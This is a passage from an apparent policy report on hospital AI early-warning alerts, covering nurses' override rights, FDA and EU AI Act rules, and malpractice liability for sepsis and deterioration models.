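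Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, sees promise in software that detects a pulse rising over six hours and connects it with a patient's history. But he also worries that companies develop tools without nurses' input and that nurses don't govern them (Hagland, 2026, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*). He wants a triage nurse involved in any redesign of triage, because a specialist in records software can explain how an alert reaches staff but not what work it interrupts.

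Hospitals argue that their staff already make the decisions, and that an unlimited right to override the software would endanger patients. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter for a coalition that included physicians' groups, warned that a worker could ignore potentially life-saving information without review, and that a hospital might face legal action for correcting a clinician's mistake. This is a serious concern because nurses can be wrong as well as the software, for example when they override a true alert.

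### Laws and contracts on overriding

California's legislature passed two bills on the subject in August 2026, both sponsored by the California Nurses Association. Governor Gavin Newsom signed one and vetoed the other on 30 September.

The new law (reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979*, 2026) requires hospitals and clinics to take "reasonable steps" to let licensed staff exercise independent professional judgement when AI informs a patient's care. It also bans them from using AI to independently perform any clinical task that legally requires a licence. The California Hospital Association took a neutral position after amendments. The law doesn't define reasonable steps or mention retaliation. A sepsis protocol that allows no exceptions might well break the law, but no court has ruled on this yet.

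The vetoed bill was more specific. Its final text, given in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), would have barred employers from punishing workers in direct patient care solely for overriding the software or relying on it. Those workers would still have had to meet professional standards and follow hospital procedures, except procedures that required them to defer to the software. The bill would also have limited one defence in lawsuits over AI.

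Legislators amended the bill three times after the hospitals' letter, and the final text addresses some of the letter's complaints. It contains no disclosure requirements, and it allows an employer to show that it acted for another reason, such as a failure to meet professional standards. Newsom still objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions of clinical standards, as Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains. Under the final text, the commissioner would not have to rule on those standards. But the commissioner would find it hard to decide whether a hospital had punished a nurse for an override or for bad care without assessing the care.

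Unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*), but this bill mattered most to a nurse in Hart's position. Even so, it would have protected such a nurse mainly from punishment afterwards, and would not have brought a doctor to the bedside.

Senator Markey introduced the Right to Override Act in October 2025. According to PolicySoup's *Right to Override Act* (2025), the bill would require hospitals to adopt policies that permit timely overrides, provide training, and set up a committee with seats for union representatives and staff who aren't managers. LegiScan lists no action since the bill went to a Senate committee that month.

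Union contracts can provide some of this without a new law. Melissa Beebe relied on one when she requested a formal discussion of the BioButton, but nurses got few clear answers. A stronger clause would require the hospital to state in writing, before the launch, the response time, the exceptions and the name of the person who can suspend the device.

### Guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI

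In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians, to write guidance for US hospitals. Their first document followed in September. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes the guidance as non-binding and lists its subjects, including governance, privacy, data security, reporting of safety events, and assessment of risk and bias. The guidance also calls for policies on local validation and monitoring, 24x7 Magazine reports.

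In June 2026, CHAI added detailed playbooks on oversight committees, risk assessments, managing systems from purchase to retirement, and supervising vendors. The Joint Commission launched a certificate in the responsible use of AI the same month. Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) describes it as voluntary and open to hospitals the commission doesn't accredit. Accredited hospitals must still meet the alarm requirements described earlier.

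The certificate covers the organisation and, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, doesn't evaluate individual products or decide which uses are appropriate. A hospital could therefore earn it with a sound committee and good monitoring policies and still use a sepsis protocol with no exception for dialysis patients. Staff can check whether the arrangements work on their own unit by asking who can suspend the alerts tonight and which doctor will respond if a nurse objects to the treatment.

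## What regulators require of these systems

The Joint Commission's certificate covers a hospital's committees and policies, whereas government regulators deal mainly with the software. In the United States, the main legal question is whether an early-warning model is a medical device, which a company normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell. The European Union also regulates medical devices and has added a law on AI whose main duties for these models start in December 2027 or August 2028.

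### The American test for a medical device

In December 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. To be excluded, software must meet all four criteria below. The right-hand column shows how they apply to a sepsis alert under the FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026).

| Criterion | What it requires | A sepsis alert on a ward |
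|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns or signals from monitoring equipment | Probably passes if it uses only routine charted measurements, and fails if it reads a monitor |
| Information | It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms and test results | Usually passes |
| Recommendation | It supports a health professional's decision and does not direct it | Fails, because "sepsis" is a specific diagnosis |
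| Independent review | The professional can check the basis for the recommendation and does not rely mainly on the software | Fails, because there is too little time to check |

The FDA's examples of software that counts as a device include software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional. Software that looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and pulse readings from the patient's record is also a device.

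Independent review is the most important criterion. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives only one answer, such as a single risk score, if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. But the FDA considers that software for a critical, time-sensitive task always fails the independent review criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to examine the reasons for its output. It adds that automation bias gets worse when people have to act urgently. A developer therefore can't avoid regulation of an urgent alert just by showing an explanation with the score.

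The FDA illustrates this with two versions of the same software, which predicts heart attacks and similar events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if the software predicts future risk in general, but it treats a version that predicts risk over the next 24 hours as a device under full oversight, even though the inputs could be identical. A doctor can take days to consider a long-term risk but may have to act on a 24-hour risk at once.

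The guidance has another pair of examples, closer to a model used on a ward. The FDA would not enforce the rules against software that estimates the risk of death at 90 days and one year after a lung transplant to help plan the operation. It would enforce them if the software used near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and guide immediate escalation of care.

The boundary is less strict than these examples suggest. At a town hall in March, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that neither alerts nor acute-care software are automatically devices. Some predictions of harm within 24 hours could also fall outside the device definition. On the invented surgical ward described earlier, a page that calls a nurse to the bedside within 20 minutes would almost certainly be a device function. A list of moderate-risk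 patients that the nurse reviews twice a shift might not be, even if the same model produced both.

The FDA judges whether a clinician has time to check the reasons for a recommendation by how urgent the decision is, but the number of alerts also matters. A nurse who gets 40 alerts in a shift can't check the reasons for each one, even if every patient has 12 hours before getting worse. The FDA's guidance warns developers against "information overload", but the term refers to too much detail about a recommendation. The FDA asks developers to describe their data and validation results and to point out missing inputs, which helps a hospital judge accuracy, but it does not ask how many alerts staff will receive.

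### What changed in 2026 and what lawyers dispute

Under the 2022 guidance, software failed the recommendation criterion if it gave a single answer or supported a time-critical decision. The FDA still holds that a single answer fails, but it now says it will not enforce the rules in the cases described above. It moved the time limit to the independent-review criterion, but the result for a sepsis alert is the same as in 2022. The first 2026 version, issued on 6 January, kept some of the old wording. Lawyers at Polsinelli pointed this out two days later in the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), and the FDA corrected it on 29 January.

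FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The law firm Covington found useful clarifications but no fundamental shift towards deregulation. Polsinelli's lawyers thought the FDA had softened its approach, though with limits that might disappoint developers.

The main legal dispute is whether the FDA can use urgency as a test. Critics of the 2022 guidance argued that Congress had put no such limit in the law. The statutory test is whether the software is intended to let a professional review the basis for its recommendation, and critics read this to mean that software that displays its reasons could qualify however urgent the case. The FDA answers that nobody can review reasons without time to read them. That argument is persuasive for an alert that demands action within minutes, but weaker for a model that gives 12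 hours' warning and sends its alerts to a nurse who reads the chart first. Covington notes that the FDA has still not defined "time critical". The guidance isn't binding, so a company could ask a court to decide.

Lawyers are also unsure how many measurements make a "pattern", which would cause software to fail the inputs criterion. The FDA now says that vital signs taken at separate clinical encounters generally do not make a pattern. Polsinelli's lawyers noticed that the agency had dropped a statement about the importance of sampling frequency, and suggested that it may be less likely to object to readings that are not continuous. However, the FDA's example treats hourly readings as a pattern. A hospital that moves from four-hourly to hourly charting could therefore weaken a vendor's case for exemption even if the software does not change.

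### Which models have authorisation

The FDA can clear a device because it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, or authorise it as a new type. In April 2024 it authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore as the first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis. It cleared eCART later that year and has since cleared TREWS.

Epic's sepsis and deterioration models are much more widely used, but hospitals adopted them without FDA authorisation. The FDA's 2022 guidance already listed sepsis alerts as devices, so practice has differed from guidance for several years. A vendor can argue that its model only informs staff, who examine the patient before deciding. The FDA's examples make that argument difficult for an urgent alert, but they aren't legally binding.

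The regulatory status of models that hospitals build themselves is more uncertain. Duke's Sepsis Watch and Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor both went into use without clearance. The four criteria depend on what the software is for, not who wrote it, so a hospital's own sepsis alert can meet the definition of a device. FDA regulations excuse licensed practitioners from registering devices they make solely for their own practice, but that exception fits a doctor who writes a small program for one clinic much better than a health system that runs a model in 21 hospitals.

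A hospital should ask a vendor whether the FDA has authorised the exact version being sold, and for which patients and purpose. If the FDA hasn't, the vendor should explain in writing why the software is exempt. The hospital should also have a lawyer review any model it builds, especially before sharing it with another organisation.

FDA clearance means that someone outside the company has examined the evidence for a stated use, though a model without clearance may also work well. Hospitals still need to test a cleared model locally, because the FDA reviews it before a hospital has chosen the alert threshold, who will receive alerts and how many nurses will respond. Once in use, a cleared model can still send a ward more alerts than its staff can handle.

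### American rules on discrimination and disclosure

A federal civil rights rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies to hospitals that receive federal health funding, whether or not their software is a medical device. Since 1 May 2025, these hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their patient care decision support tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each of those tools. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's protections for gender identity but did not remove the general duty on decision tools.

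The rule covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, including paper scores. NEWS2 uses none of the listed characteristics, but many machine-learning models use age, so a hospital will probably have to examine those models. The hospital can still use age, which is a risk factor for many illnesses.

Checking a model's inputs won't find every problem, because a gap like the one between P-WIN's results for white and Black patients can arise even in a model that doesn't use race as an input. The rule also bans discrimination through such tools more generally, so a hospital should compare results between groups for every model. This duty concerns fairness, so a hospital could meet it with a model that sends too many alerts for every group.

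A separate federal rule, HTI-1, applies to companies that sell certified electronic health records. From January 2025 it required them to give users 31 items of information about each predictive model they supply. These include the model's purpose, inputs, training data, known risks, tests of validity and fairness, and schedule for updates. A hospital can use the list to find out, for example, whether a sepsis model takes antibiotic orders as an input.

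In December 2025, the federal health department proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove these "model card" requirements as part of a wider deregulation. A hospital should check whether HTI-5 has become final before relying on HTI-1, and should write the same list into its contract either way.

The 31 items in HTI-1 don't include alerts per patient-day or the positive predictive value per alert. Another part of the rule, more relevant to alert burden, requires certified electronic health record systems to collect users' feedback on rule-based alerts and let the hospital export it, along with what each user did in response to each alert. This requirement doesn't cover predictive models, although a hospital needs the same data for them.

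### When a model is high-risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. A medical model can fall into this class because the Act lists its use or because it is a regulated product.

The list includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". This covers software that ranks patients arriving at an emergency department, but not models that monitor patients already on a ward.

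A ward model is instead likely to be high-risk as a medical device. This applies if the AI is a device or a safety component of one, and the device needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products. Nils Lölfing, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, said this covers devices in roughly Class IIa and above (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*). EU device rules put software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in at least that class, so a sepsis or deterioration model will normally qualify.

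A plain NEWS2 calculator would not count as AI under the EU AI Act, because the Act's introduction excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, although it could still be a medical device. The FDA's test does not distinguish between such software and AI, so a simple rule that sends urgent sepsis alerts can be a device in the United States.

Triage software can fit both descriptions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, address this overlap. In the passage Eglovitch quotes, triage systems are high-risk under the rules for regulated products if they are medical devices and need outside assessment. This classification affects when the duties begin.

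| System | Why it is high-risk | Main duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Triage software that is not a device needing outside assessment | Listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Triage software that is such a device | Regulated product, under the draft guidelines | 2 August 2028 |
| Sepsis or deterioration model on a ward | Regulated product | 2 August 2028 |

The dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. It postponed the duties by 16 months for listed uses and a year for products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission invited comments on the draft guidelines on triage until 23 June. A hospital with triage software would be prudent to prepare for the earlier date.

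Many existing systems will be exempt from the new duties for longer. If a model is on the market before the date set for it, the Act's high-risk rules will apply only after a significant change to its design. The exemption covers later copies of the same model, so a hospital could buy an unchanged 2027 product in 2029 and the exemption would still apply. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. This deadline may apply to public hospitals, depending on whether they count as public authorities.

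The exemption could discourage vendors from improving ageing models. A model whose performance has drifted may need new inputs or retraining, but a large enough change would make it subject to the full set of AI duties. Medical device rules limit this risk because they still require manufacturers to monitor their products and correct safety problems.

### Human oversight and the hospital's duties

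Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it isn't working properly, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse an output and stop the system.

Article 26 sets duties for deployers, the organisations that use a system, which here means hospitals. A hospital will have to:

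- use the system according to its instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a risk, and report serious incidents
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
- tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

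The requirement for authority matters for nurses like Adam Hart, who had no recognised right to challenge the sepsis protocol. A European hospital could not name such a nurse as the overseer and deny them the power to reject the software's output, but it could name the model's owner instead and leave bedside nurses without that power. Article 26 doesn't make everyone who receives an alert an overseer, so the hospital still needs its own rule on overrides.

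Whether triage software is high-risk as a listed use or as a product affects which duties apply, as well as when they start. For listed uses, patients must also be told that the software is helping to make decisions about them, and public hospitals must assess its effect on fundamental rights before they start using it.

Since February 2025, every hospital that uses AI has had a duty to address AI literacy, meaning staff's understanding of the systems they use. The July amendment made this duty easier to meet. Hospitals must take measures to support literacy, taking into account staff's experience and the setting, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A general course would probably satisfy the duty, although the Pakistani trial suggests that such a course is not enough.

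The Act requires developers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but no article limits false alerts or requires a figure for alerts per day. A regulator could use the oversight duties against a hospital with an overloaded unit, because staff who receive more alerts than they can read have neither the time nor the support to oversee the system. However, the hospital would have no fixed alert limit to meet.

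### The European vote on medical devices

The rules for medical AI may change again before they apply. The AI Act applies directly to regulated products in Section A of its Annex I, but only to a limited extent to those in Section B, where each industry's own law is meant to contain the AI requirements. The July amendment moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices in Section A.

MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* gives the device industry's account of the negotiations. The European Parliament wanted to put the AI requirements into each industry's law, so that companies would have one process to follow. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to keep both sets of rules, and its position prevailed.

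The amendment partly remedies the duplication between the Act and device law. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements can be relaxed because device law already gives equal or better protection. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, including the developer's duty to design for human oversight, but not the hospital's duties in Article 26.

A separate proposal could remove those duties. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would move medical devices to Section B, as Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains. Parliament's health committee has approved a version that keeps most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the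 full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026. The Council must also agree before the revision becomes law.

The move may change less for developers than it seems. Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, a statement from the notified bodies' association, says that the same requirements would otherwise have gone into device law. The change could be bigger for hospitals, because Article 26, which sets deployers' duties, does not apply to products in Section B. When lawmakers moved machinery there, they told the Commission to carry over the requirements for design, quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports, but not the duties of deployers. If they treat medical devices the same way, hospitals would no longer have a duty under the AI Act to give overseers training and authority. The final text of the device revision should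 show whether that protection remains.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, software with a medical purpose is a device under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. Northern Ireland follows EU device rules. Great Britain's rules are older than the EU's and place much software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. The agency has planned for years to tighten the rules, and in September 2025 it announced a national commission to advise on new ones for AI in health care.

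England's health service also has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Under DCB0160, a hospital appoints a clinical safety officer, lists the ways the software could harm patients, and records how it will control each one before launch. The hospital can include alert fatigue on that list, with a limit on daily alerts as the control and a named person to check it. But the standard doesn't set a limit, and a hospital that considers only wrong predictions could leave alert fatigue out.

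## Who is liable when a patient is harmed

Liability law decides who pays for injuries that safety regulation fails to prevent. Courts have said little about medical AI so far. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed 803 court cases and analysed 51 rulings on physical injuries from AI or other software, many of them outside health care. There appears to be no published ruling or settlement from 2025 or 2026 about an early-warning model.

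Claims may still have been made. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that most malpractice cases settle out of court and out of the public record. The rest can take years. The prominent recent lawsuits concern chatbots. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes one that the parents of a 16-year-old filed against OpenAI in August 2025. For ward alerts, lawyers have to reason from general principles and cases about other software.

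### What a patient has to prove

Most claims would be for negligence, which has four parts. The patient or family must prove all of them.

- Duty: the defendant had to take care to avoid harming this patient. Clinicians and hospitals clearly have this duty, but whether a software vendor does is disputed.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person in that position would have taken.
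- Causation: the patient would have avoided the injury if the defendant had taken proper care.
- Harm: the patient suffered an actual injury.

A clinician can make a wrong decision without breaching the duty of care. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains that English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have accepted the decision, and whether that view is logically defensible. American courts traditionally judged doctors against customary practice. Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, quotes a 2024 restatement of American malpractice law that instead sets the standard at what similar providers regard as competent. Under that standard, a nurse who ignored an alert could not defend herself by saying that everyone on the ward ignores alerts.

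Causation may be the hardest part of a sepsis claim. In the TREWS study, about 14% of patients died when staff responded promptly to the alert, and about 18% died when they did not. Even if delay explained the whole difference, it would account for four of every 18 deaths in the second group, or 22%. A court normally requires a probability above 50% that the delay caused the death, so a family would need evidence specific to the patient, such as several hours of untreated shock. Some American states allow a claim for a lost chance of survival, which would suit these cases better.

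### Four kinds of claim

The table shows what a patient would have to prove about each party's conduct, in addition to causation and harm.

| The clinician | Against the clinician | Against the hospital | Against the vendor | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a wrong alert | Signs at the bedside would have stopped a careful clinician | The protocol ordered treatment and made no exception for such patients | A specific flaw caused the alert, and a safer design was available | The treatment was reasonable given what staff knew |
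| Overrides a right alert | A careful clinician would have treated the patient | It had no rule for a second opinion or a repeat check | The alert left out or misstated something important | An examination gave good reason to doubt the alert |
| Misses an alert among many false ones | The clinician had time to respond | Managers knew, or should have known, that staff had too many alerts | It recommended unsafe settings or concealed the rate of false alerts | Staff were treating sicker patients, and the hospital had set and enforced an alert limit |
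| Relies on the model's silence | The patient looked ill enough to need help without an alert | It dropped older checks or didn't tell staff how many cases the model misses | It knew, or should have known, that the model missed such patients | The older checks would have missed the patient too |

Adam Hart's case could easily have become a claim of the first kind. If he had given the routine infusion and the fluid had entered the woman's lungs, her lawyers could have argued that a careful nurse would have noticed the dialysis catheter. They would have had a stronger case against the hospital, because its protocol apparently made no allowance for dialysis patients.

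When a clinician overrides an alert that turns out to be correct, their strongest defence is that they examined the patient properly and recorded the findings. A clinician can reasonably doubt the diagnosis an alert suggests if nine in ten alerts are false, but that is a weak excuse for not seeing the patient.

A missed alert carries the most legal risk for the hospital. The Joint Commission warned hospitals about alarm fatigue in 2013, so they can hardly claim it was unforeseeable. In *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) imagine a clinic that buys decision software, possibly for sepsis, and assigns its doctors more patients because checking the output takes less time than a full assessment. The doctors start to approve whatever the software recommends. Giorgetti and colleagues argue that such a doctor may take the blame for a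 workload that the clinic set, much like the "liability sinks" described earlier.

Mello's slides give an example of the fourth kind of claim. A fictional tool called VitalSign checks 60 items in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when the risk of sepsis reaches 25%. It replaced a check at the start of each shift, in which nurses observed the patient and used a simpler, less accurate calculator. VitalSign gives no alert for Mr Park, whose baseline vital signs are unusual because of his illnesses and recent surgery. By the time his nurse notices that his condition has worsened, he has severe sepsis, and he dies.

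The hospital could argue that VitalSign finds more sepsis than the old check did. That supports the decision to buy it, but Mr Park's family could reply that the nurse might have caught his sepsis if the hospital had kept the old check as well. The family would still have to prove that the old check would have detected his sepsis, and his unusual vital signs might have misled the simpler calculator too.

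### The hospital's own decisions

A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence. It can also be negligent in how it chooses, configures, staffs and monitors a system. Mello and Guha describe *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which patients who accused the hospital of failing to update a surgical microscope's software could sue for ordinary negligence instead of medical malpractice. A patient could make a similar complaint about a model that nobody checked after launch.

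Skipping local testing could itself be a breach, but a test that finds a weakness gives the hospital knowledge that a court can hold against it. Berz notes that English law takes a defendant's special knowledge into account. If a silent test suggests that a model misses more events in Black patients, as P-WIN's did, a hospital that launches it without further checks will find it hard to claim later that it did not know of the risk.

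In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Mello says that tools relying on human review may be more likely to create liability for hospitals and clinicians, because lawyers can connect an error to the way people used the software. She also thinks a poor, opaque model may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because errors in an opaque model are harder to prove. If she is right, hospitals have a perverse legal incentive to choose opaque software.

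### Why it is hard to sue the vendor

In the United States, people injured by a faulty product can often sue its maker without proving carelessness in the ordinary sense. Courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product because it isn't a physical object, and one court in a non-medical case held that algorithms aren't products. Most states also require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design existed.

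According to Mello and Guha, a patient must show how and why the software made an error, not just that it made one, and this is very difficult with a complex model. A sepsis model that misses 40% of cases may be working as its maker described. Federal law also blocks state injury claims over some devices that the FDA has authorised, so a model's device status can affect a lawsuit.

In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court upheld a claim that a confusing screen had led doctors to think they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. The patient could point to a particular design fault. The same reasoning might help a patient whose alert went to a nurse who had already gone home, since anyone can understand that fault without knowing how the model calculates risk.

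In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, which reached Alabama's supreme court in 2023, heart-screening software classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", and the patient died weeks later. The error resembled a missed alert. The case against the doctors could go to trial on the argument that they should have questioned the result. The court dismissed the negligence claim against the developer, partly because the software licence left final decisions to the doctors and partly because the developer was not a health-care provider under state law.

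The law may be changing, as Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, says courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). But Hilbert was speaking of AI in general, and a sepsis vendor could still rely on a licence like HeartWise's.

### How contracts move the loss

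A contract can also determine who bears the cost after a patient wins a lawsuit. Suppose a court orders a hospital to pay $2 million because of a fault in a model, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fee of $200,000. The hospital or its insurer has to pay the other $1.8 million. The contract may even include an indemnity that requires the hospital to cover the vendor's losses.

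Mello and Guha think hospitals can bargain for better terms because many developers are competing for their business. They suggest that developers should pay for errors in the model's output and hospitals for poor deployment or misuse. These are hard to separate for an early-warning model. If the hospital raised the threshold to reduce alerts and the model then missed a patient, each side could blame the other. The contract should therefore state what sensitivity the vendor promises at a given threshold, for which patients, and who may change the threshold. It should also require the vendor to carry enough insurance, because a bankrupt vendor could not honor an indemnity.

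### What mock jurors think of disagreement

With so few real cases, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. In a study in NEJM AI, 1,334 American adults judged cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* report the results for the brain bleed.

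| What jurors knew about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | about 33% |
| It found the bleed | 73% |
| It found the bleed, but half of its positive results are false | 49% |

In the cancer case, 79% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour, compared with 64% when it had missed it. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so the AI's result changed how careless the doctor seemed. When jurors were told how often the AI's positive results were false, they no longer penalised the radiologist for disagreeing with it. Usually, far more than half of a ward model's alerts are false, so telling jurors its error rate might help a clinician even more, though the study did not test a ward alert.

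Reading a scan before seeing the AI's result may also affect how people judge a radiologist. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a later study of 282 people, in which 74.7% sided against a radiologist who read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's warning. The share was 52.9% when the radiologist had also read the scan beforehand. A ward doctor can't examine every patient before an alert arrives, but a recorded examination afterwards might similarly persuade jurors that the doctor took care.

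Other experiments tested how people judge treatment decisions. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, described a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor received AI advice to give either the standard chemotherapy dose or one five times as high. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts. Participants rated the doctor's decision from 1 (least reasonable) to 7 (most reasonable).

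| The doctor's decision | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejects standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepts unusual advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejects unusual advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Every group judged a doctor who rejected standard advice more harshly than one who accepted it. When the advice was unusual, accepting or rejecting it made little difference to the judgments. Tacconelli and colleagues say the newer results replicate the older ones. The pattern is the same, but in the American results the penalty for rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71.

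A sepsis alert that triggers a standard protocol most resembles the standard advice in the experiment, so overriding it may look bad to a jury. The comparison is loose, because rejecting that advice meant giving a very unusual dose, whereas a doctor who overrides an alert often waits and checks again. The participants also read a short text alone, without hearing expert witnesses from both sides or discussing the case as real jurors do.

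### The incentive to obey, or to leave no record

Grayson Baird, a radiology researcher, told Penn State: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A doctor who gives unnecessary antibiotics runs much less legal risk than one who wrongly dismisses a sepsis alert, because any harm is usually smaller and harder to trace. Doctors may therefore be legally safest if they treat every flagged patient, including the many who don't have sepsis. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports the same concern about radiologists, who may order needless scans to protect themselves.

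The results also give hospitals a reason to keep fewer records. In the brain-bleed case, jurors sided with the radiologist more often when there was no AI than when the AI had disagreed with the radiologist. A hospital might decide to delete scores, or to avoid storing alerts that staff didn't answer. Even a silent test raises this concern, because it leaves a list of patients whom the model flagged but nobody warned.

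Deleting alert logs is a poor strategy for a hospital that has a duty to keep them, because missing logs would weaken its position in court. Berz describes *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, in which an employer had failed to measure noise as the law required. The court therefore viewed the worker's evidence more favourably and was sceptical of the employer's. But in *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, a missing call log did not count against the defendant because there had been no duty to keep it. The EU's AI Act will require logs to be kept for at least six months, but patients in England usually have three years to sue, so hospitals should keep them longer than six months.

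Complete logs can also protect staff, for example by showing that an alert never arrived. Mello recommends recording the model's inputs, output and version, along with the clinician's reason for accepting or rejecting the advice.

### Must a doctor defer to a better machine?

If software makes fewer mistakes than doctors, a patient might argue that ignoring it is negligent in itself. The argument has four steps.

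1. A doctor must take reasonable precautions, even if many colleagues don't.
2. The machine makes fewer mistakes than the average doctor.
3. Following it therefore reduces this patient's risk.
4. A doctor who accepts a higher risk without a good reason has breached the duty of care.

Berz accepts much of the first step. English courts have been willing to question a doctor's failure to use available diagnostic technology when the possible harm was serious. But they also consider how burdensome a precaution would be, and England's health service lists 29 compliance steps for introducing AI.

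AI models are more accurate than doctors at some tasks. Berz cites a study in which groups of AI models were more accurate than 85% of doctors on written cases. She also cites evidence that hospital models can miss up to two-thirds of critical cases, so a patient would need local test results to show that the hospital's model was better than the doctor.

She objects mainly to the third step. A machine that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform this doctor, or may do badly for patients like this one. Courts are reluctant to decide what happened to one person from statistics about a population. A defender could reply that treatment guidelines also rest on averages, yet courts accept them as evidence of good care. Doctors may also be poor judges of when they are the exception. In the Imperial College simulation, physicians stopped 29% of the safe recommendations.

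Berz objects to the fourth step, arguing that a doctor can't reasonably be expected to follow advice without grounds to trust it. She would require a doctor to justify departing from AI advice only if the tool has legal approval, a body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it gave that advice. If these conditions were met, unease alone would not justify rejecting the advice.

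The last condition is the most debatable. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. Berz answers that current testing of AI doesn't provide the same assurance. That is a fair point today, but it would be weaker if testing improved. Explanations also did little to help clinicians spot bad advice in the experiments described earlier, so requiring them may add less protection than she expects.

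For most ward alerts, the argument fails at the second step, because the alert is a poor diagnosis. It works better as an argument for examining the patient. American lawyers sometimes express reasonable care as *B* < *P* × *L*, meaning that a precaution is required if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of harm (*P*) times its severity (*L*). In the invented hospital, one alert in ten is right and each takes half an hour, so staff spend about five hours for each true event they find. A court could easily find this burden small compared with a preventable death, provided the hospital has the staff. Giving antibiotics to all ten patients would be much harder to justify.

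### The EU's new product liability rules

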